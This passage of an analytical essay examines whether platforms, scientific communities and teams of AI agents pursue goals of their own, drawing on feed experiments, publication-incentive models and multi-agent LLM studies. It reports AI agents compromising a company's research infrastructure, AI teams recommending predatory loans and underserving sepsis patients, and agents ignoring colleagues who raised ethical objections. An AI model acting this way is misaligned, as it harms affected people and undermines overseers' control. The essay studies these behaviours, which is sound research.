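### How far a platform can steer people

It is possible to measure a platform's influence without first deciding which candidate is the agent. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define performative power as the largest average change in people's behaviour that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. An investigator chooses the participants, the behaviour and the list of possible changes. In symbols,

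P = max over f of (1/N) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where N is the number of participants, z(u) is what participant u does now, z_f(u) is what u would do after change f, dist is the distance between the two, and E averages over chance.

Suppose a video site could switch to any of three new rankings, and the behaviour of interest is how many minutes a day three viewers spend on angry videos.

| Viewer | Now | Ranking A | Ranking B | Ranking C |
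| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 10 | 16 | 4 | 25 |
| Ben | 20 | 32 | 8 | 5 |
| Cara | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Average viewing | 20 | 26 | 14 | 20 |
| Average change per viewer | – | 6 | 6 | 10 |

The site's performative power is 10 minutes a day, the change produced by ranking C, which alters behaviour most even though average viewing stays the same. Ranking A increases the time spent on angry videos and ranking B reduces it, but both count as a change of 6 minutes. The measure therefore describes the site's capability to change a stated behaviour with a stated set of actions, but not the direction in which the site will change it. Hardt and colleagues consider it an advantage that the measure can be used without knowing the firm's objective or whether the firm achieves it.

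The same definition works for other participants and other kinds of firm. The participants could be creators, who might make longer videos if the algorithm favoured long ones. *Performative Prediction* (2023) applies the idea to how far a firm can shift traffic by changing the traffic forecasts it publishes.

Since P is a maximum, testing a single change gives a lower bound. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) did this for web search in *An engine not a camera*. They studied Google's practice of moving rival shopping services down the results and giving its own a prominent box, for which the European Commission fined it €2.42 billion in 2017. They asked 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged some search pages before they appeared. The extension recorded 56,971 clicks over five months. After cleaning, 45,625 remained, almost all on Google.

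When the extension swapped the first two results, the share of clicks going to Google's top result fell from 43% to 24%. Moving that result down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power over clicks on the top result is at least 0.27 per search. On searches where Google shows a shopping box, ads, boxes and a drop of one place together reduced clicks on the top result by 66%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited people they could contact personally, so their sample was not random, but the Commission had found a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places.

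A platform's performative power, meaning its ability to change how its users behave, limits how much its goal can matter. A firm can profit by predicting what people will do, or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or sell. Hardt and colleagues prove that the extra gain from steering is small if performative power is small. A platform with little influence over its users can't do much harm by pursuing the wrong goal. If its performative power is large, we need other evidence to tell what goal it is pursuing.

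### What changing a feed does

Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown the user, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated every tweet, with the two sets mixed together.

| Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones | Difference in standard deviations |
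| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users said they wanted the political tweets chosen by the algorithm less than the most recent ones, even though Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Increasing engagement is therefore a better hypothesis about the algorithm's goal than giving users what they say they want. Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets shown to each person by how much that person said they valued them. The resulting selection was less angry. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer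 tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Because there were only about twenty tweets to choose from, the result is weak evidence of what a platform could do with all its posts.

That study measured reactions to single tweets. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead observed 1,256 X users for three days and then altered their feeds for a week. A language model picked out posts that expressed, for example, hatred of the other party or support for political violence. Moving these posts down cut people's exposure to them by 91% and made people feel 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. Showing more of them made people feel 2.5 degrees colder. The anger people reported while scrolling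 fell by about 5 points out of 100 when they saw fewer of these posts and rose by about as much when they saw more, but this effect had gone by the final survey.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) tested X's algorithm as a whole by randomly assigning 4,965 users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among the 1,206 who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12, but didn't change how people felt about the two parties. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on opinions, perhaps because users kept following the conservative activists they had discovered through it.

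The algorithm's conservative tilt is weak evidence that X's owner, Elon Musk, wanted this shift. The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more common and liberal ones only 3% more common, but Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a similar tilt when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, under different owners. Musk could still have chosen to keep the tilt.

### Does the platform want anger?

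The experiments leave little doubt that Twitter's feed amplified anger in 2023. There are three main possible explanations. Promoting anger might be a goal in itself, which the platform would pursue even when that hindered its other goals. It might be a means, because angry posts raise engagement and the platform pursues engagement. Or it might be a side effect of something else in the ranking formula, and contribute nothing to engagement. Records of past behaviour can fit all three explanations, just as they can fit many different goals.

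Two interventions would help separate them. The first is to make calm posts as engaging as angry ones and let the algorithm retrain. Kenton and colleagues tested the mouse the same way, by cutting the link between a possible means and the end it might serve. The second is to remove any advantage the formula gives to angry posts.

| Reading | Calm posts become equally engaging | Engineers remove the advantage of angry posts |
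| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Anger stays high | Anger returns by another route |
| Means to engagement | Anger falls | Engagement falls, unless anger returns by another route |
| Side effect | Anger stays high until somebody changes the formula | Anger falls and engagement doesn't |

Facebook once did something close to the second intervention. From 2017, its algorithm counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes, according to internal documents reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021). Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the suggestion that Facebook was promoting rage, and describes engineers who had to decide how to weight new signals of engagement. Facebook eventually set the angry reaction's weight to zero. According to Nieman Lab (2021), users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as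 active as before.

This best fits the side-effect reading. A company that valued anger for its own sake would have made the change only under pressure, though this company was under pressure. The reported results are about misinformation and violence, so they don't show how much anger was left.

Other evidence supports the second reading, that anger is a means. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) studied 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube and hid rude and hateful text from some of them for six weeks. Those users spent 9% less time on Facebook, and an index of their engagement across the three sites fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Some of this could be because they had about 7% fewer posts and comments to read. However, in a separate experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6 percentage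 points more likely to open the comments, even though they were not paid extra to do so.

On X, by contrast, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement when they moved hostile posts up or down, though most of the differences were in the direction expected if hostility increases engagement. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Some of the alternatives promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and others added news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Averaged over all five alternatives, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

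X seems to have calmer posts that hold people's attention at least as well as the ones its algorithm was choosing. That counts against the idea that the algorithm was successfully maximising time on the site. It may have been pursuing other kinds of engagement, such as replies, or it may have been bad at finding the calmer posts. The result doesn't rule out the first reading, that the algorithm pursued anger for its own sake, because such an algorithm would also have passed up the extra minutes. To rule that out, X would have to train its own algorithm on how people respond to the calmer feeds and see whether it adopts them.

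The results of these studies can be explained without assuming that anger is a goal. Twitter's algorithm also made readers slightly happier, and X's showed 21% more posts from entertainment accounts than the chronological feed did, which would be surprising if the goal were to make people angry. The most plausible explanation combines the other two readings, in proportions that differ between platforms.

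### When creators and users respond

The larger system of company, algorithm, creators and users could still keep anger high even if no part of it aims to. If the system regulated anger as a thermostat regulates temperature, people would replace any anger that was removed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found instead that when a browser extension hid toxic text from users, those users wrote 30% less of it on Facebook and 25% less on Twitter. But they also spent 22% more time on related websites where the extension hid nothing, so some may have found their arguments there.

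Kalra (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, replacing the ranked feed with random posts for some of them. Their exposure to toxic posts fell by 27% and their use of the platform by 35%. If the 27% is a drop in the number of toxic posts they saw, and not in the share of their feed that was toxic, the drop in use could account for all of it. Users with random feeds also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. Such compensation would be expected if the system defended a particular level of toxicity, but it is far from enough to show that it does.

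Such tests don't show how creators would respond, because creators won't change how they write when only 742 people have installed a browser extension. Stray and colleagues expect a stronger effect if a platform changed the feed for everyone, because creators would have a reason to post more constructively. Creators might equally learn to disguise rage as compassion. A platform could find out by changing the ranking for a whole country or language and tracking what creators post over the next year. Researchers could run the same experiment more cheaply on a private copy of a network such as Moltbook, whose members are AI agents.

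### What outsiders can learn

Most of these experiments did not need the platform's permission. Browser extensions can record, hide and reorder posts, and Gauthier and colleagues used X's own setting for switching between feeds. Researchers can use these methods to measure performative power and the effects of a feed on its users. But extensions don't capture what people do in phone apps, and a company can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. Outsiders also can't see which candidate posts the algorithm left out, or what target its engineers set.

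The European Union's Digital Services Act partly fills this gap. Under Article 40, approved researchers can request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health. They apply through a national regulator, under detailed rules that have applied since October 2025. Records of what an algorithm recommended, or of tests the company has already run, would be much better evidence about goals than a volunteer's feed. But the Act does not let researchers order new experiments, such as retraining a company's algorithm on calmer posts.

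Outsiders could approximate that experiment with test accounts that respond to calm and angry posts equally often. If the accounts' feeds became calmer, that would be good evidence that anger is not a goal, but the feeds might stay angry only because the algorithm also learns from other users.

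## Scientific research with AI

Science has a declared goal, knowledge, whereas outsiders can only guess what target a platform's engineers have set. Science also has rewards that anyone can count, such as papers and citations. Researchers presumably want both knowledge and rewards, and the same work often brings both. To tell which one a research community's behaviour tracks, we have to look at cases where a method produces more papers but less reliable findings.

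### How methods worsen without cheating

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulate 100 laboratories in which nobody cheats. Each lab has a level of effort, e, from 1 to 100, which measures how carefully it works, and a power, W, which is the probability that it detects an effect that really exists. In the simplest version, each time step goes as follows:

1. Each lab starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, so careful labs start fewer.
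2. The lab tests a new hypothesis, which is true one time in ten.
3. If the hypothesis is true, the result is positive with probability W. If it is false, the result is still positive with probability α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).
4. Journals publish every positive result and no negative ones.
5. One lab closes, the oldest of ten drawn at random. A new lab replaces it and copies the methods of the most successful of another random ten, occasionally with a small random change.

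The labs begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which makes α 5%. The formulas give the following averages for one lab over 100 steps.

| Effort | Studies started | Papers | True findings | False findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 62 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 76 | 19.9 | 6.1 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 68.0 | 8.0 | 60.0 |

A lab with an effort of 74 publishes only about 0.6% more than one with 75, but new labs copy it slightly more often. Once 74 is normal, a lab with 73 has the same advantage. Over a million steps, average effort fell to a low level and most published findings were false. At the lowest effort, a lab publishes almost nine times as many papers as at the start and 1.6 times as many true findings. But a reader who can't tell which findings are true faces a literature that is 88% false instead of 36%.

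The labs in the model behave as if their objective were to maximise publications, and when one way of publishing more is blocked, they shift to another. When Smaldino and McElreath held effort constant and let power change, the labs evolved methods that made every result positive. When they held power constant, as a funder might by insisting on large samples, effort fell instead. Neither outcome is a goal of any lab in the model, and no lab tracks how methods are changing.

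Real research shows at least one of the symptoms. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the five decades, although a widely cited 1962 paper had urged researchers to increase power. This suggests that the research community does not adjust its methods whenever they stop producing knowledge. But it doesn't show that selection is responsible, because researchers may also run small studies deliberately to publish more. Smaldino and McElreath think both probably happen.

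### How science corrects itself

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, repeating studies and penalising labs whose findings failed did not stop labs from becoming careless. Labs lost the equivalent of 100 papers for each failure, yet their effort eventually fell to the minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. Smaldino and McElreath explain that some careless labs always escape detection, and other labs copy them.

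However, the model probably understates what replication can do. Its labs choose studies to replicate at random from up to a million published results, while a lab lasts only about 100 steps on average. Once the literature has grown, most labs will close before anyone tests their work. Real replications mostly target recent papers, and in psychology 90% are of work less than ten years old, so real labs are more likely to still exist when a replication of their work fails. But Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that psychologists replicate less than 1% of their research.

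*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* rebuilt the model from *The natural selection of bad science* without the original authors' knowledge. Seven years after the original paper was published, Smaldino and McElreath (2023) reported a programming error in a correction. Labs in the model had always used the initial replication rate instead of their own. The main conclusions survived, and the error doesn't affect runs in which the replication rate was fixed.

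One result no longer holds. In the original runs, the replication rate that labs inherit from one another rose from 1% to about 8% on average, and the paper attributed this to weak selection. But in the faulty program the inherited rate had no effect on what a lab did or how well it fared, so selection could not have raised it. A rate that changes at random and can't go below zero drifts upwards on average, and a rough calculation from the model's settings gives about 8% by the end of a run. Anyone who infers a collective's objective from a steady trend could similarly mistake random drift for the pursuit of a goal.

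Some journals have changed their incentives by offering registered reports. Referees review the plan of a study before anyone carries it out, and the journal publishes the paper whatever the result. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* cites a study by Allen and Mehler that found negative results were much more common in these papers than in the general literature. Researchers who choose this format may also test riskier hypotheses, so the format may not account for the whole difference. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, full credit for negative results would remove most of the advantage of careless work. A lab with the lowest effort would publish 1.6 times as many papers as a careful one, instead of almost nine times as many. The remaining advantage exists because careful work takes longer.

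Errors can be corrected much faster when checking takes little effort. OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026, many of them with formal versions. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

The team that rebuilt the model could have spent its time on something more novel, so the goal of gaining knowledge has some influence on what researchers do. But a replication is also a publication, so this case doesn't fully separate that goal from the goal of publishing more. A cleaner test would change only the rewards. For example, randomly chosen hiring committees could read three papers by each candidate without seeing how many more there were. If younger researchers in those fields started running fewer,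 larger studies, it would suggest that publication counts had been driving their methods.

### More papers on fewer topics

AI changes how much researchers can publish, and perhaps what they choose to study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and checked its judgements against experts' judgements. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier.

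However, the range of topics shrank by 4.63% in research with AI, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. This research clustered in areas that already had plenty of data.

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused the gains. Well-funded and ambitious researchers may adopt new tools first, and they would have published more anyway. The same problem affects the narrowing, because researchers in fields with large datasets have more reason to adopt AI. The method also misses AI use that papers don't mention, which matters more now that many researchers use AI for writing and coding.

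The narrowing of research topics is at most evidence of shared incentives. If AI turns existing data into papers quickly, everybody has a reason to work where the data are, even if nobody wants science to be narrower. Funding a large open dataset in a neglected field would test this. If researchers with AI tools moved there and the range of topics widened again, incentives would explain the pattern. A community that had narrowness as a goal would try to undo the change, for example by rejecting papers from the new field. Hao and colleagues recommend AI systems that help to gather new observations and run experiments, which would weaken the incentive to work where data already exist.

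Narrowing is also not clearly bad for knowledge. Hao and colleagues point out that overlapping work makes results easier to replicate and extend, and the literature on small effects would have benefited from more overlap.

### arXiv limits submissions

arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal, has had to deal with the increase in output directly. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The latest month's submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

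On 1 October 2026, arXiv therefore limited everyone to two submissions a month. Nobody may have more than three active submissions at once, and rejected papers count towards the total (Avasthi, 2026). Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI and improves its moderation.

The collective changed its own rules in response to a problem, which the traffic on Pigou's two roads could not do. But the new rule protects the moderators' time and doesn't measure what a paper contributes, so a careful proof and a thin one use up the same allowance. Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on the moderators' capacity instead of on how much science people are doing.

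The limit also leaves the incentive to publish largely unchanged. It allows 24 papers a year, while evolutionary biologists newly hired by France's national research centre in 2013 had published an average of 22 in their entire careers, according to figures that Smaldino and McElreath cite. The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so five co-authors could still post ten papers a month by taking turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do.

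The doubling in papers since 2024 is weak evidence of how many more problems science is solving. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a lab can double its papers by cutting its effort from 75 to 22, but its true findings rise by only 17%. AI might equally let researchers do careful work faster, in which case true findings could double too. Determining which is happening requires a measure of results.

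### How much research AI does

AI companies have begun to publish such measures for their own research, though most of the measures still describe activity. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October 2026, but this figure doesn't measure the quality of the work.

OpenAI's success rates are more useful because they estimate how often agents finish a delegated research task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the latest figures.

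| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how the company measured success up to July. An AI agent classified each task as a success or failure when it could determine the outcome, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases. If failures are harder to confirm than successes, leaving out those cases makes the rates too high. People also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

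The rise since March may partly reflect better choices about what to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of one kind of task and 10% of another. If the easier kind grows from 26% to 72% of all tasks, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who learn what their agents are good at make the human-machine collective more capable, but this is a different kind of progress from improving the agents.

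Anthropic estimates the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads, which *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own successors. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervise. The share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on a six-level scale from no AI to full autonomy. None of the work reached full autonomy, but over 90% was at least a collaboration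 between Claude and people.

The index weights tasks by human working time. The threshold probably explains part of its sharp rise, since a modest improvement can move many tasks from "collaborating" to "leading" at once. The ratings also came from a model judging its own model family's work, and outsiders can't check them against the records. Even if the 26% figure were accurate, it would measure who does the work, not how much faster the company solves its problems.

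METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But the estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

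METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, comes closer to a fair test of capability. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave everyone eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone worked towards the same result, so nobody could score well by producing more code or running more experiments. However, METR fixed people's hours but not the cost of the AI, so this wasn't an equal-budget comparison. The pilot also covers only one task, which was already chosen for the participants and has an obvious measure of success.

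Choosing the task may be the harder part of research. Researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that were discussed in the interviews, but that AI had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why a company is a better candidate than a field

An AI company meets List and Pettit's conditions for a group agent fairly easily. OpenAI's evaluations and forecasts represent its situation, its plans include an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it has a budget and managers who can act on both. OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, but nobody could impose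 a shutdown on the whole field of machine learning.

On 7 August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59%, but increased use by other models made up about 85% of the loss, so total use fell by only about 2%. The company as a whole may have been pursuing its research goals by another route, or many researchers may each have taken up idle machines for their own experiments. OpenAI mentions anecdotal reports of researchers finding other uses for the computers. Records of who reassigned the machines would help to distinguish between these explanations.

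A scientific field has no such records, because nobody assigns its resources as a whole. Its literature describes the world in great detail, but contradictory papers can remain in it for decades, and scientists keep citing findings that others have firmly discredited. No procedure requires the field to choose between contradictory papers. A field also can't sign a contract or promise to solve a problem by March 2028. Universities, funders, journals and arXiv can do these things, and each may well be a group agent, but they have different budgets and often want different things from the same researchers.

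## Teams and populations of AI agents

Researchers can rerun a team of AI agents with one rule changed, which they can't do with a scientific field. This makes such teams a good place to look for preferences or aims that a group has but its individual members lack. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their test to groups of language models, each with its own instructions. So far, most of the evidence comes from a simpler comparison between a team and a single agent running the same model on the same task.

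### A consultancy and a software team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on 12 tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. In ten of them, a client asked a simulated consultancy for a business proposal in a situation where a US federal agency had taken action against a real company. Agents with roles such as research director or web-search intern emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the proposal. The single agent got the same list of roles and had to simulate the discussion itself.

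The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coding agents that approved one another's code. The team had to write one program that recommended 50 news articles from a collection in which fake news tended to attract more views, and another that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

| Task | Business score | Ethics score |
| --- | --- | --- |
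| Consultancy proposals | Marks from a language model using a rubric from consulting competitions | Marks from a language model on eight principles from Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave |
| News articles | Total views | Share of misinformation |
| Sepsis | Average cost per patient | Share of sepsis cases missed |

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. In one task, which Shen and colleagues describe in a summary of the work, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, on the grounds that this was predatory, and proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 out of 1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing.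 It scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

Single agents refused more often than teams, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap in ethics scores. On the original scale of 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams with refusals included and 2.27 points higher without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical (0.38, against 0.72 for single agents).

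The gap depends heavily on the model. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's for Opus 4.1 and its successor.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News articles | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |

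Shen and colleagues found similarly large gaps with Claude Sonnet 4 but none overall with two OpenAI models. The lack of a gap is weak evidence that the OpenAI models were as ethical in teams as they were alone, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

To find out what caused the gap, Shen and colleagues first sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and different hierarchies, roles and contact lists. None of these differences mattered much. They then read transcripts, which suggested two explanations. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering ethics, whereas a single agent saw the whole problem. When some agents did raise ethical concerns, others ignored their emails and stopped writing to them.

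### A shared goal or a lost one?

These results have at least three possible explanations. The team may have acquired a goal of its own, it may have pursued the assigned business goal harder than one agent would, or it may have stopped considering ethics when it divided the work.

We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, because the tasks trade one aim off against the other. In a later version of the sepsis task, treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and the target is an average of $1,000 per patient. That pays for treating 14 patients in 100, but 28 in 100 have sepsis. A team that forgets about missed cases but remembers the budget will therefore get much the same scores as one that is determined to save money.

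*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in teams of one manager and eight coders. Using a more capable model evidently doesn't eliminate the gap between teams and single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. On the news task, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the other models.

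Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, single agents outscored teams by an average of 24 points. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, so they statistically account for 84% of it. On the news task, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The language model had access to each run's outcome before it read the transcripts, which may have influenced what it recorded.

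Srinivasan and colleagues' changes to the teams are better evidence. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety wasn't enough either. Teams improved most reliably when one coder was in charge of safety, with the power to change any file, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements for everyone. This suggests that the problem was more that nobody in particular had to deal with safety than that the coders hadn't heard about it.

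The consultancy offers the best evidence that a team can have a goal of its own. Its agents cut off colleagues who object on ethical grounds, which may be the group defending its aim, but could also result from each agent writing only to those who help with its own task. One could test this by having an agent hold up the work for another reason, such as missing data, and seeing whether the others cut it off too.

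A more decisive experiment would change the sepsis task by adding a requirement for the whole program that is easy to meet and has nothing to do with ethics or money, such as a particular output format. It would also remove every mention of cost.

| Explanation | The harmless requirement | When nobody mentions cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The team has its own goal of saving money | Teams meet it | Teams still spend less than single agents |
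| The team pursues the assigned goal harder | Teams meet it | The difference in spending disappears |
| The team loses requirements when it divides the work | Teams miss it more often than single agents do | The difference in spending disappears |

I expect the third explanation to do best, at least for software, because it fits what happened when one coder took charge of safety. If it does, the word "goal" adds little to a description of these teams. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the members of a team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer have no objectives of their own, so the whole system is the smallest unit that acts independently. On that view, whoever set up the team assigned its business goal, so the goal didn't emerge from the members' interaction.

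### How group size changes a preference

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies populations of agents that have no task except to agree with one another. In their game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, such as "short" or "tall". Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and doesn't know that it belongs to a larger population.

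All agents in a population ran the same model, which was Qwen QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. An agent can have 1,365 different memories, counting the empty one. Flint and colleagues worked out how likely each model was to choose each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate populations too large to run directly. They tested 11 pairs of words, and the results differed from the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

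- **Strengthened:** a population settled on the word its members already preferred far more often than their initial preference would suggest.
- **Created:** GPT-4o agents had no clear preference between "White" and "African", but populations of 3, 10, 100 and 1,000 settled on "African" in 60%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs.
- **Reversed:** a Llama agent initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay".

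An invented example shows how a group can reverse its members' preference. Suppose each agent starts with word A with probability 0.7. When two agents pick different words, the one that said A switches with probability 0.5, but the one that said B switches with probability only 0.2. Agents that match keep their word. In a mismatch, B then gains a user with probability 0.4 and A gains one with probability 0.1. The probability that N agents all end up with A is

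(3.1ᴺ − 1) / (4ᴺ − 1)

where 4 is the ratio of those two probabilities and 3.1 is 0.3 + 0.7 × 4.

| Agents | Probability of settling on A |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | Almost 0 |

The first few choices often decide the outcome in a small group, but a large group has enough mismatches for the difference in stubbornness to override the initial preference.

In Flint and colleagues' simulations, larger populations were also more predictable. The population size at which the outcome became certain was 2 for Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White". With "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and those of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", although the four models had nearly the same initial preference. Large Llama populations sometimes never agreed,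 for instance when choosing between "old" and "young".

A group can have a preference that its members don't show when asked individually. But this preference comes entirely from how the members respond to their memories, which can be found by testing a single agent, as Flint and colleagues did to build their simulation. Testing an agent with an empty memory reveals only some of its dispositions.

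The population's agreement on a word behaves like a convention, such as driving on the left, rather than like an agent's pursuit of a goal. For some models and pairs of words, agreement on either word is stable, so a large population that started out agreed on the less favoured word would return to it after a small disturbance.

Flint and colleagues stress that they use "misalignment" to mean a gap between the population's choice and its members' initial preferences. The bias is internal to the game and isn't evidence of a departure from human values. They tested only populations in which every agent runs the same model and can meet every other agent.

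*Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) reports on over 10,000 communities of language-model agents that discussed mathematics questions and political statements. The agents began largely indifferent and became more convinced as they talked. Discussion made them more accurate on mathematics and often moved their political opinions to the right. A model borrowed from physics, in which agents tend to yield to social pressure, used only the initial opinions to predict how individual agents' opinions would change. As in the word game, it seems possible to explain the group's shift without attributing a mind to the group.

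*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reviews several studies of aligned agents in misaligned groups, including the one by Shen and colleagues, and criticises them for using different notions of alignment. Shen and colleagues measure how well proposals follow Claude's constitution, while another study counts an agent as aligned if it sticks to its own default opinion. Großmann adds that none of the studies establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

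The first criticism matters more. When a population of agents settles on an unexpected word, that isn't evidence that a consultancy will recommend predatory loans, so one can't combine such results as measurements of one effect. The second criticism matters less because comparing a team with a single agent only requires both to use the same model, even if that model has faults.

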